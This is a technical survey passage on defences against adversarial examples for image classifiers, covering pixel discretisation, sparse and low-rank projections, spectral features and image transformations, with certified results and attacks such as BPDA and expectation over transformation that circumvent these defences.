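Chen and colleagues also proved that discretisation works on an idealised dataset. Each image starts as a skeleton whose pixels are all drawn from a set of true codewords, any two of which are at least Γ apart. Random noise then shifts each pixel by at most Γ/8. If Γ > 16ν, where ν depends on the noise and the amount of training data, the frequency method finds every true codeword to within ν with high probability.

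They prove that the defended system then withstands any change of up to 5ν, provided F tolerates errors of up to ν in the codewords. They describe this as a fivefold gain in robustness.

The triangle inequality shows where the five comes from. Once we allow for the noise, the attack and the error in the codebook, a pixel is at most Γ/8 + ε + ν from the learned version of its own codeword. It is at least Γ − Γ/8 − ε − ν from any other learned codeword. The map therefore picks the right one whenever

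ε < 3Γ/8 − ν

If Γ is more than 16ν, the right-hand side is more than 5ν. The fivefold gain therefore comes from the assumed ratio between Γ and ν, and a larger ratio would allow a larger gain.

The result is also slightly stronger than the proposition. The defender fixes the codebook before any attack, so every allowed change to an image produces the same discretised image. The map is then an exact normaliser for these inputs, and F only has to label that one image correctly.

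If the codewords are 0 and 1 and the learned codebook is exact, the limit is 0.375. MNIST roughly fits this description, but some of its pixels are grey, and an attacker needs only a few of them.

### A certificate for real images

To deal with those grey pixels, Chen and colleagues devised a certificate, a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a particular image. They first find the codewords that each pixel might end up as. If the nearest codeword is at distance D from the pixel, the attacker can reach another codeword only if it is within D + 2ε of the pixel, because a change of ε can move the pixel up to ε closer to one codeword and ε further from the other.

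With codewords 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, an attacker can change the rounded value only of pixels between 0.4 and 0.6. An image with ten such pixels has 2^10, or 1,024, possible discretised versions. If F labels all of them correctly, the image is safe from every attack within the budget.

The table gives the results for 10,000 MNIST test images. Chen and colleagues gave up on an image and counted it as a failure if it had too many versions. The limit ranged from 2^25 to 2^30, depending on the budget.

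| Budget | Images certified (%) | Images with too many versions to check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 96.43 | 1.30 |
| 0.15 | 69.01 | 29.18 |
| 0.20 | 24.96 | 74.38 |
| 0.30 | 4.31 | 95.67 |

At a budget of 0.1, the certificate covers 96.43% of images, compared with 94.18% for the best previous certificate, which needed a much more elaborate method. At 0.3, it covers only 4.31%, mainly because the check required too much computation. The classifier, apparently the adversarially trained one, kept 97.24% accuracy under the BPDA attack at that budget, so its true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between 4.31% and 97.24%.

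For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues only counted the versions of an image that an attacker can produce. The median MNIST image has about 2^47 versions, or 140 trillion, because an attacker can switch about 47 of its 784 pixels. With 300 colours, the median CIFAR-10 image has about 300^276 versions, a number with 684 digits.

A large number of versions does not prove that an attack will succeed, since F might label them all correctly. Chen and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for a normally trained classifier, whose labels can change over tiny distances. They again use one-pixel images to explain why a better codebook would not help. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 consists of 100 short intervals whose labels alternate. A codebook with two values merges dozens of intervals that need different labels. A codebook with 100 values can keep them separate, but then changing any pixel by 0.01 moves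 it into the next interval. This argument rests on plausibility, though the results under BPDA support it.

### A separate codebook for each image

A dataset can contain millions of colours even if each image has only a few. A stop sign, for example, is mostly red and white. Feng and colleagues therefore choose a new codebook for every image.

Normalising inputs can provably help on a variant of MNIST in which each digit has two shades of grey, at least w levels apart on the 0 to 255 scale. The normalising map finds the darkest and lightest pixels and splits all pixels at the midpoint between them. If the attacker changes each pixel by less than w/4, the darkest and lightest values each stay within w/4 of the original shades. The midpoint therefore moves by less than w/4 and still separates the two sets of pixels. A second step turns the darker set black and the lighter set white, which recovers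 the same black-and-white digit every time.

For an image with shades of 150 and 250, the adaptive map works against any change smaller than 25 levels. Rounding to 0 or 255 would turn the whole image white even without an attack. Every fixed codebook with at least two values has a rounding boundary, and this dataset includes digits with a shade right next to it, so a change of one level can break up the digit. The adaptive map also has boundaries, but they lie among low-contrast images, which the dataset excludes.

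For photographs, Feng and colleagues group the colours in a small copy of the image and keep only colours at least 3ε apart. An attacker can influence which colours are kept by changing the image. To limit that influence, the researchers first blur the image, more strongly in flat areas than near edges.

The table shows accuracy under a BPDA attack for adversarially trained classifiers. RESISC45 is a dataset of aerial and satellite photographs, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The two versions with adaptive codebooks were trained on transformed images, but the fixed-codebook version was not.

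| Dataset and budget | No map (%) | Fixed codebook (%) | Adaptive codebook (%) | Adaptive codebook and blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.72 | 52.91 | 50.14 | 51.97 |
| RESISC45, 8/255 | 43.89 | 46.27 | 45.24 | 53.33 |
| Imagenette, 4/255 | 75.97 | 78.70 | 79.90 | 80.71 |

On its own, the adaptive codebook beat the fixed one only on Imagenette. The largest gain was on RESISC45, when Feng and colleagues added the blur, which also brought clean accuracy to 88.24%, compared with 82.00% without any map. Nothing made much difference on CIFAR-10, whose images are too small to blur much without losing detail.

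The full method helped more against attacks that are limited by the total size of the change and can therefore alter a few pixels a lot. Accuracy under this kind of attack rose from 12.09% to 52.44% on RESISC45 and from 20.15% to 38.46% on CIFAR-10. In one example, the blur and the codebook together erased isolated black and pink specks that the attack had left on a picture of an island.

These gains mostly held up against the attacks that Feng and colleagues tried. Three other adaptive attacks did no better than the one in the table. Square Attack lowered the RESISC45 figure from 53.33% to 50.6%. That difference could be due to the sample of 500 images, or the gradient-based attack could have missed some damaging changes. An attack aimed more directly at the choice of colours might find others.

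The method still depends on adversarial training. A normally trained classifier, even one retrained on the transformed images, had an accuracy under attack of 2.46% on CIFAR-10 and 3.42% on RESISC45.

### Breaks in normal forms for rotations and orderings

Rounding merges values that differ slightly, whereas a normaliser for rotations undoes a change that may be large. If an attacker can rotate an object and also shift its points slightly, the normaliser should ideally be continuous, so that the change in the normal form shrinks to zero as the shifts do. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that for many common symmetries no continuous normaliser exists.

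Sorting works well for a list of numbers whose order does not matter, because if no number moves by more than 0.02, no entry in the sorted list changes by more than 0.02. Points in a plane are harder to normalise. Suppose we sort the points (0.50, 0) and (0.51, 1) from left to right. Moving the first point to (0.52, 0) reverses their order, so the heights in the normal form switch from 0, 1 to 1, 0. Moving one point by 0.02 has changed each height in the normal form by 1.

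No other rule for ordering the points can avoid such jumps everywhere. Suppose a continuous rule determines which of two points comes first, and the points are at opposite ends of a stick that turns slowly through half a circle. The points stay the same distance apart, so the order cannot switch without a jump, and the point that came first at the start must still come first at the end. But the points have now swapped places, which leaves the same unordered pair, so the rule must put the same position first as it did at the start. The other point is now in that position and must therefore come first, which is a contradiction.

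Normalising rotations causes a similar problem. One natural rule rotates a set of points about a fixed centre until the first point is directly to the right of the centre. Suppose the centre is at (0, 0), the first point is at (0.01, 0) and the second is at (1, 0). If the attacker moves the first point to (−0.01, 0), the rule rotates everything by 180 degrees, and the second point ends up at (−1, 0). Wang and colleagues' hue normaliser had the same weakness when its reference pixel was nearly grey.

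Dym and colleagues show that every normaliser for rotations in two or more dimensions is discontinuous somewhere if the object has at least as many points as dimensions. They also prove that F(T(x)) is continuous for every continuous F only if the normaliser T is continuous. With a discontinuous normaliser, even a classifier whose scores vary smoothly can give very different scores to two nearly identical objects.

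Dym and colleagues looked for such a break in equiadapt, a published software library that learns how to orient three-dimensional objects. Near a set of points that all lay on one line, the orientations chosen for pairs of almost identical inputs differed by 111% on average, relative to the size of the matrix that describes an orientation. Near an ordinary set of points, they differed by 0.0017%. The final network's output differed by about 4% near the points on a line and 0.09% near the ordinary set. The library therefore does have such a break, but they did not test whether it changed any labels. Few real objects have all their points on a line, so an attacker who can make only small changes to the input may be unable to get close to this break.

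Averaging the classifier's outputs over several normal forms can remove the discontinuities. For rotations in a plane, the system can make one version of the input for each point, rotated so that the point lies in a fixed direction. Each version's weight falls to zero as its point approaches the centre, where the discontinuity occurs. Dym and colleagues call this a weighted frame and prove that it keeps the whole system continuous.

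On MNIST digits turned into 100 unordered points, Dym and colleagues got a clean accuracy of 88.7% by averaging over 25 versions of each digit, compared with 85.6% by sorting the points from left to right. They did not attack either system. Continuity alone would not stop an attacker, because it does not limit how fast the output can change. Dym and colleagues leave open whether weighted frames could provide such a limit.

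## Sparse and low-rank projections before a linear classifier

Rounding cancels a small perturbation only if the original pixel values are not close to a rounding boundary, and photographs contain colours that are. A projection can help a linear classifier even without cancelling the perturbation. If it keeps only a few directions of change, an attacker who can alter every pixel slightly has much less effect on the classifier's score.

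### How small changes add up

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the products w_i x_i. Suppose the attacker adds e_i to each coordinate, and no e_i is larger than ε in size. The score then changes by w·e. To raise it as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, for a total change of

ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_N|) = ε‖w‖₁

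To lower the score, the attacker does the opposite. The total usually grows with the number of coordinates N, so in a large image, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a map called a sparsifying front end. It writes the input x as a combination of N fixed patterns ψ_1, …, ψ_N and keeps only the K patterns whose coefficients are largest in absolute value. The patterns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the coefficient of ψ_k is ψ_k·x. If at most K coefficients of an input are non-zero, the map returns that input unchanged.

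Suppose that the attack does not affect which patterns the map keeps, and let S be the set of kept patterns. Only the part of e that lies along those patterns reaches the classifier, so the score changes by

|e·P(w)|, where P(w) = sum over k in S of (ψ_k·w) ψ_k

An attacker who knows the projection gives the perturbation the same signs as P(w), which changes the score by ε‖P(w)‖₁. If the attacker ignores the projection and uses the signs of w instead, the change is never larger and is usually smaller.

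For example, suppose each input has 100 coordinates, two of which are 1 and the rest 0. A linear classifier has a weight of +1 on the first 50 coordinates and −1 on the last 50, with no constant, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.1. Without a projection, the attacker can shift the score by 0.1 × 100 = 10, although clean scores lie between −2 and 2. If a projection first keeps the two largest coordinates and sets the rest to 0, the attacker can shift the score by only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

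Different weights on the raw inputs would not solve the problem. Suppose the label is positive when both 1s are among the first 50 coordinates and negative when both are among the last 50. To withstand the attack, a linear classifier needs w_i + w_j + b > ε‖w‖₁ for every positive pair and −(w_i + w_j + b) > ε‖w‖₁ for every negative pair. Averaging each condition over all its pairs and adding the results gives

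(average of the first 50 weights) − (average of the last 50) > ε‖w‖₁

The left side is at most ‖w‖₁/50, so no linear classifier on the raw inputs can be fully robust unless ε is below 0.02. After the map is applied, the weights of ±1 work for any ε below 0.5. As in the five-bit problem, a robust linear classifier exists only after pre-processing. Rounding would also work here, since every entry is 0 or 1, but the front end does not need the non-zero values to be equal.

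### When the attack changes which patterns the map keeps

The limit of 0.5 comes from the assumption that the map keeps the same patterns. An attacker can change the coefficient of ψ_k by at most ε‖ψ_k‖₁. Let M be the largest of the values ‖ψ_k‖₁, and let c be the size of the smallest non-zero coefficient of the clean input. In the worst case, the attacker reduces that coefficient by εM and raises an unused one from 0 to εM. The map still keeps the right patterns if c − εM > εM, or

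c/ε > 2M

In the example, c and M are both 1. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker can take a positive input, reduce both 1s to 0.4, and set two empty coordinates among the first 50 to −0.6. The map keeps the two false entries and discards the real ones, so the score falls from 2 to −1.2 and the label changes. Under the damage formula, the score would have fallen by only 1.2, to 0.8.

Real images have many small coefficients rather than exact zeros, so the gap between the smallest kept coefficient and the largest discarded one has to exceed 2εM. Marzi and colleagues note that a smaller K lets this condition hold for larger perturbations but discards more of the image.

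Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, turn this kind of condition into a certificate for individual inputs. Their map describes an image with patterns learned from data, and it pays a penalty for large coefficients, so it uses few patterns. They measure an "encoder gap" τ, which says how far the unused patterns are from coming into use. A linear classifier on the coefficients keeps its label under any perturbation of length up to

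min( τ/2, ρ√(1 − η)/d )

Length means the square root of the sum of squared changes. ρ is the winning class's lead in score, η measures how much the patterns overlap, and d is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. The first term limits changes to the set of patterns the map uses, and the second keeps the label from changing. On 200 MNIST digits, the certificates were comparable to those of randomised smoothing, a standard method that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. However, the certified length cannot exceed half the penalty parameter, and a larger penalty makes the description of the image cruder.

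### Random weights and localised patterns

The front end's benefit depends on how P(w) compares with w. If the weights consist entirely of patterns that the map keeps for some image, P(w) equals w for that image and the map removes none of the damage. Marzi and colleagues therefore analyse a typical classifier, whose weights are independent draws from one distribution with mean and median zero. If μ is the average absolute value of a weight, the damage without the map is about εμN.

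Theorem 1 covers an attacker who ignores the map. It states that the damage divided by K approaches εμ as K grows, so the front end reduces the damage to about K/N of its original size. (The original formula omits ε. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, a follow-up by the same group, restore it.)

Theorem 2 covers an attacker who knows the map. It also assumes that the weights are bounded, that the patterns are localised (‖ψ_k‖₁ grows no faster than log N), and that each pattern's largest entry satisfies a condition. With high probability, the damage is then at most proportional to K times a power of log N. Both theorems assume that the attack leaves the choice of patterns unchanged.

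Localised patterns help because the attacker has fewer pixels with which to change each coefficient. A one-pixel pattern has ‖ψ‖₁ = 1, so the attacker can change its coefficient by up to ε. A pattern spread evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has ‖ψ‖₁ = 28, which raises the limit to 28ε.

The second bound also holds when the weights are not random. If no weight exceeds W and no ‖ψ_k‖₁ exceeds L, then ψ_k·w is at most WL, so each kept pattern contributes at most εWL² to the damage, and all K together contribute at most εKWL². Randomness matters only for the comparison with the undefended classifier, because without it that classifier's damage might be small too.

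For small images, this bound is too loose to be useful. With N = 784, K = 16, W = 1 and L equal to the natural logarithm of N, it is about 711ε, while the worst case for an undefended classifier with the same limit on its weights is 784ε. Trained weights are also not random, so the case for using the front end on real images depends on experiments.

### Telling 3s from 7s

Marzi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s. They then represented each image as a combination of wavelets, which are short waves confined to part of the image, kept 2% of the coefficients (about 16 per digit), and retrained the classifier on the sparsified images. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the attack budget of 0.25 corresponds to 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

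| Attacker | No map (%) | 2% of coefficients kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20 | 98.59 |
| Ignores the map | 0 | 97.31 |
| Knows the map | 0 | 94.62 |

Discarding 98% of the coefficients did not reduce clean accuracy, because a few wavelets are enough to tell the two digits apart. Other pairs of digits gave similar results, and keeping between 1% and 5% of the coefficients worked best.

The attack behind the 94.62% used a closed formula rather than a search. It found the patterns that the map keeps for the clean image, computed P(w), and changed each pixel by ε according to the signs of P(w). This is the strongest attack only if the map keeps the same patterns for the perturbed image. When the map kept a larger share of the coefficients, the attack did less damage than the one that ignored the map, so it was not the strongest available to an attacker who knew the map. Marzi and colleagues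 said that better iterative attacks were easy to devise, but did not test them because they considered such large shares impractical.

### Iterated attacks and neural networks

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues added the missing search with an attack that perturbs the image, checks which patterns the map now keeps, recomputes P(w) for those patterns, and repeats. This attack was stronger than the closed-formula attack when the map kept many coefficients or the budget was large. In the setting of most interest, where the map kept 2% of coefficients and the budget was 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, the linear classifier scored 95.37% against the closed-formula attack.

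They also extended the argument to neural networks. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. As long as no unit switches between passing on its value and replacing it, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so the damage formula applies with that function's weights. A small perturbation should switch few units. But an attacker who starts from a random point within the budget can switch many at once, and the formula does not cover the resulting change.

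The experiment on all ten MNIST digits used a four-layer network, a map that kept 3.5% of the coefficients, and a perturbation budget of 0.2.

| Attack | No map (%) | Front end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 42.01 | 85.35 |
| One step based on the linear approximation | 28.43 | 78.27 |
| Repeated steps based on the linear approximation | 7.36 | 74.38 |
| Repeated gradient steps from 100 random starts | 5.12 | 61.04 |

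The front end lowered clean accuracy only from 99.31% to 98.97% and helped against every attack, but an evaluation that stopped at one gradient step would have overstated accuracy under attack by 24 points. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper, had reported 84.04% accuracy for the same kind of network against a single-step attacker who knew the map, despite a larger budget of 0.25.

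Changes in which patterns the defence keeps do not seem to explain most of its failures. For most images, the defence kept most of the same patterns after the attack, and the overlap was about the same whether it failed or succeeded.

*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) takes on the harder case of photographs with a stronger version for CIFAR-10. This version learns its patterns from small patches of the training images and keeps the 15 largest coefficients for each patch. It then sets any coefficient below a threshold to 0 and replaces each of the others with its sign multiplied by a fixed scale for that pattern. This last step is a form of rounding, and it stops the attacker from making small changes to the remaining coefficients. A second network converts the result back to image size for the classifier.

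They attacked the system with BPDA, using 100 random starts. In the last two columns below, the length of the change is limited to 0.6 and the sum of the absolute changes to 30.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Each value within 8/255 (%) | Limited length (%) | Limited sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 79.41 | 43.27 | 52.09 | 19.98 |
| Sparse front end | 85.45 | 37.33 | 60.47 | 47.13 |

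Under the budget that both were designed for, the front end is 6 points less accurate than adversarial training, but it has higher clean accuracy and does much better under the other two budgets. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for one kind of change, while all three attacks can affect the front end only by switching coefficients on or off. The figures may still be too high, since in a version that kept one coefficient per patch, raising the number of random starts from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy under attack from 44.79% to 34.89%, and more starts might lower it further.

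### Projections that keep the same directions for every input

The sparsifying front end is non-linear because it keeps different patterns for different inputs. A simpler, linear map projects every input onto the same few directions. If V is the projection and u contains the weights that a linear classifier applies to its output, the score is u·(Vx) = (Vᵀu)·x, which is also a linear score on the raw input x. The projection therefore cannot make a robust linear classifier possible where none existed, though it may steer training towards more robust weights.

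Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove that a prediction is safe if its score in the direction of the correct label exceeds ε‖Vᵀu‖₁. This threshold is the damage formula for ordinary linear classifiers, with Vᵀu in place of w. They compare principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the training data vary most, with sparse PCA, which builds each direction from only a few pixels. Using fewer pixels tends to reduce ‖Vᵀu‖₁, but this helps only if the scores do not shrink as well.

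The experiments put a small neural network behind the projection, so the certificate did not apply. On MNIST, a one-step attack with a budget of 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, while sparse PCA kept it above 95%. With a budget of 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. Sparse PCA had only a slight advantage in telling aeroplanes from frogs under the gradient-free Square Attack.

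Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, use a fixed projection to obtain guarantees for a neural network. They start from randomised smoothing. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two labels receive shares p_A and p_B of the votes, no perturbation shorter than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winning label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. More noise gives a stronger guarantee as long as the classifier can still recognise the image. In n dimensions the noise has a length of about σ√n, but a projection onto r directions reduces this to σ√r. If the image itself lies close to those directions, it loses little, so the classifier can tolerate more noise.

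On CIFAR-10, Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 directions for each colour channel. When at least 35% of test images had to be certified against perturbations of length 1.0, their method had a clean accuracy of about 65%, compared with about 50% for the previous method. The previous method was better for very small perturbations, because the projection discards some useful detail.

They then convert this into a guarantee against changes of up to ε in every coordinate. Such a change can be as long as ε√n, which is about 55.4ε for a CIFAR-10 image. After projection onto r directions, its maximum length is between ε√r and ε√n, depending on how localised the directions are. With 100 coordinates and a single direction, this maximum is ε if the direction uses one coordinate and 10ε if it uses all of them equally.

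Finding the exact value is NP-hard, so Awasthi and colleagues compute an upper bound, which keeps the guarantee valid. For a projection found with sparse PCA, the bound was 30.22ε. The same certified length therefore protects against changes about 1.8 times as large in each coordinate as without the projection. The coordinates are coefficients of the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of smooth waves, so the result is not a guarantee for the usual pixel budget. The method also needs images that lie close to a small set of localised directions. CIFAR-10 images do so fairly well, with a reconstruction error of at most 0.0345.

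Low-rank maps without such guarantees have a weaker record. *ME-Net* (2019) randomly discards pixels and fills the gaps on the assumption that the image has an approximately low-rank structure. Together with adversarial training, it scored 62.5% on CIFAR-10 under the stronger of two attacks designed for it, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later broke it along with twelve other defences. Recent results can also be hard to interpret because the attack tested may have been too weak. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) cut an attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20% by removing a small set of directions from ready-made perturbations, but an attacker who knew about the projection could have avoided those directions from the start.

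### Features from the geometry of the data

Sparse and low-rank maps assume that a few patterns or directions describe the data well. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, rely instead on the distances between examples. They link any two examples that are at most T apart, and then assign a number v_i to each example. The numbers have an average of zero and their squares add up to 1. Among all such assignments, they choose the one that minimises

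sum over linked pairs of (v_i − v_j)²

Nearby examples therefore tend to get similar numbers, and the classifier uses v_i as a feature. Repeating the minimisation gives further features, with each new set of numbers required to be uncorrelated with those already found.

Suppose the data form two clusters. Examples in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, examples in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and T is 6ε. An attacker who moves every example by up to ε can change each distance by at most 2ε, so all pairs within a cluster stay linked and no link forms between the clusters. If the clusters are equally large, every example in one gets 1/√n and every example in the other gets −1/√n whatever the attacker does, so the map is an exact normaliser.

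In general, the features may change a little. Let λ₂ be the minimum of the sum above and λ₃ the minimum for the next feature. A minus sign marks values computed with the threshold T − 2ε and a plus sign those with T + 2ε. Garg and colleagues prove that the list of all n feature values moves by a distance of at most

2√2 · √( (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) )

apart from a possible change of sign throughout. The bound is small if the data have one clear division that hardly depends on the threshold, and no second division that is almost as clear. The method does not use labels, so nothing guarantees that the division corresponds to the classes.

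It does in one artificial problem that is difficult for ordinary networks, where the classes are two spheres with the same centre and different radii. No linear classifier on the raw coordinates can separate them, even without an attacker. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so a suitable distance threshold links the points on the inner sphere and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. With high probability, the features then map nearly all of each sphere to a single point, and a linear classifier can separate the two points even under attack.

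The system adds each new input to the graph of training examples and recomputes the features, which is slow. Garg and colleagues tested 20 features with a linear classifier on 1,000 MNIST digits, and one version beat a small adversarially trained network when the perturbations were large. But attacking the features directly would have taken too much computation, so they used transfer attacks from that network. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might do more damage.

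They also checked whether the bound is related to the robustness of classifiers that do not use these features. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they compared the bound with the error rate of an adversarially trained network under attack. After they removed one outlier, the correlation was 0.52, so pairs with a clearer division in the graph tended to be easier to defend.

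## Image transformations and attacks that take them into account

Many developers have tried running each photograph through ordinary image-processing software before classifying it, which is simpler than using sparse or low-rank projections. JPEG compression, blurring and similar operations mostly need little computation and work with any classifier. In 2017 some of them seemed to stop most attacks. Researchers then designed attacks that took the operations into account, and accuracy fell to zero or near zero.

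### What the transformations do to an image

JPEG compression rounds the coefficients of wave patterns rather than pixel values. It separates brightness from colour, cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 patterns, ranging from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. It then divides each pattern's coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Decoding the file multiplies that number by the step size. With a step size of 20, a coefficient of 49 becomes 40 and one of 51 becomes 60. The step sizes are generally larger for finer patterns, so compression mostly removes fine detail, including some adversarial noise.

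As with rounded pixel values, an attacker can push the coefficients across rounding boundaries. Each of the 64 patterns has length 1, and the absolute values of its entries add up to between 6.6 and 8. An attacker who may change every pixel by 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale can therefore change any one coefficient by at least 52. At quality 75, a common setting, the standard step sizes for brightness run from 5 to 61, so every coefficient is within 30.5 of a boundary. Unless the pixels are close to black or white, the attacker can make any one coefficient round to a different value. JPEG is therefore not an exact normaliser at this budget, although the classifier may still give the right answer.

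Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so it works well against perturbations that vary sharply between adjacent pixels but not against smooth ones. A light 3-by-3 Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks a checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8 levels to less than a tenth of a level. If the attacker raises a whole patch of pixels by 8 levels, the same blur leaves the change intact except at the edges of the patch. An attacker who knows about the blur can therefore choose smoother perturbations.

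Total-variation minimisation redraws the image with as little fine-scale variation as possible. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with values 0.50, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.53 has a total variation of 0.09, and a row with a sharp edge, such as 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, has 0.6. Flattening the first row moves each pixel by only 0.015, while flattening the second moves each by 0.3. A map that balances low variation against closeness to the original will therefore tend to remove small ripples and keep strong edges. The version that Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, proposed as a defence first discards about half the pixels at random. It then looks for an image z that minimises

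(distance between z and the input on the kept pixels) + 0.03 · (total variation of z)

They also proposed image quilting, which rebuilds the input from pieces of other images. Their database held a million 5-by-5 pixel patches from unattacked training images. For each position in the input, the method finds the most similar patches in the database, picks one, and joins it to its neighbours along the least visible seam. The output therefore contains no pixels altered by the attacker.

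However, the attacker still influences which patches quilting uses. Quilting works like the codebooks for pixel colours, but each codeword is a patch of 75 numbers instead of a single colour. If two patches in the database match part of the image almost equally well, a small change to the image can determine which one is used. Chen and colleagues say that their arguments against rounding pixels extend to defences that work on patches.

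### Tests against attackers who ignored the map

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes: total-variation minimisation, quilting, JPEG compression at quality 75, rounding to 3 bits, and cropping. The cropping defence enlarged 30 random crops of each image and averaged the classifier's predictions. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76% of clean images correctly, but without a transformation most of the attacks succeeded on nearly every image. It classified 30% to 40% of the attacked images correctly with total-variation minimisation or quilting, and 40% to 60% with cropping.

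Training the network on transformed images helped further. The best defences then stopped 60% of attacks by someone who knew the network's weights, and 90% of attacks made on an ordinary network and transferred to the defended one. These attacks changed pixel values by 8% on average, a large perturbation.

The attackers in these tests never took the map into account. Guo and colleagues defined their stronger attacker as one who knows the model but is "unaware of the defense strategy". Although they had criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, they didn't test their own against an attacker who knew the map. They expected it to hold up because the best maps were random and had no usable derivative.

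The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that total-variation minimisation slows prediction because it solves an optimisation problem for every input, and that image quilting lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Attacking through a map without a useful gradient

If pixel values are rounded before classification, the gradient with respect to the input is almost always zero, because a tiny change to a pixel rarely crosses a rounding boundary. A standard gradient-based attack therefore can't use the gradient to choose how to change the image. A slightly larger change may still cross a boundary and alter the prediction.

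Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients, and they devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around it. The attacker chooses a smooth function g that roughly imitates the map T, and then repeats these steps:

1. Apply the real map to the current image x and run the classifier on T(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to its own input, at the point T(x).
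3. Carry that gradient back to the pixels of x as if T were g, by multiplying it by the derivatives of g.
4. Move x a small step in the direction that should raise the error, trim the change to the perturbation budget, and return to step 1.

The attack counts as a success only if the real system, with the real map, gives a wrong answer, so a poor choice of g can make an attack fail but cannot produce a false success.

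For many maps, g can be the identity function, g(x) = x. Compression and denoising are supposed to leave an image looking much the same, so T(x) is close to x. With this choice of g, step 3 passes the gradient back unchanged. The identity wouldn't work for a map that moves parts of the image around. If T mirrored the image, the identity would assign each gradient to the wrong side, and the attacker would have to use the mirror operation as g.

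Chen and colleagues used a closer imitation for rounding. With codewords c_1, …, c_k, their stand-in for a single pixel value x is the weighted average

g(x) = ( sum over t of c_t · e^(−α|x − c_t|) ) / ( sum over t of e^(−α|x − c_t|) )

Codewords close to x get the most weight. As α grows, the nearest codeword dominates and g approaches the exact rounding map. With codewords 0 and 1 and α = 10, the value used for MNIST, g rises smoothly from almost 0 to almost 1 and is steepest at 0.5.

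Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.40 and 0.10, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.15. The map rounds both to 0 or 1, and a linear classifier computes the score

1 − 2·T(x_1) − 3·T(x_2)

Both pixels round to 0, so the score is 1 and the label is positive. The true gradient is zero. The stand-in has a slope of about 2.1 at 0.40 and 0.007 at 0.10, so the estimated gradient is about −4.2 for the first pixel and −0.02 for the second. Raising either pixel should therefore lower the score, and the first is close enough to the rounding threshold of 0.5 to cross it. After two steps of 0.06, the first pixel is at 0.52 and rounds to 1, so the score drops to −1 and the label changes.

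The identity function would also have worked here. Chen and colleagues' stand-in, a weighted average, always has a positive slope between the lowest and highest codewords, so an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient takes the same steps with either function. The weighted average is more useful when the attack also uses the gradient's size, or when the codewords are whole colours and a change in the red value can switch a pixel to a codeword with different green and blue values.

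Using g only in the backward direction is important. When Athalye and colleagues also replaced the map with g in the forward direction, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and completely ineffective against another, because it was searching for inputs that fool an approximation of the system. BPDA usually takes more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many steps.

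Blurring is a weighted sum of pixel values with an ordinary derivative, so an attacker can compute gradients directly through the blur and the classifier together.

### Averaging over random transformations

Attacks are also harder when total-variation minimisation uses random pixels or quilting chooses at random among similar patches. The same image then produces a different output each time, so a perturbation tuned to one output may fail on the next.

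Against a random transformation, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average. The gradient of the average error over all transformations equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing several transformations at each step and averaging their gradients. This method, called expectation over transformation, combines easily with BPDA. It multiplies the computation for each step by the number of draws, which can be as low as eight.

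Randomness also helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If a perturbed image fools the system 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. With a deterministic map, resubmitting the image doesn't help because the result is always the same.

### The 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations

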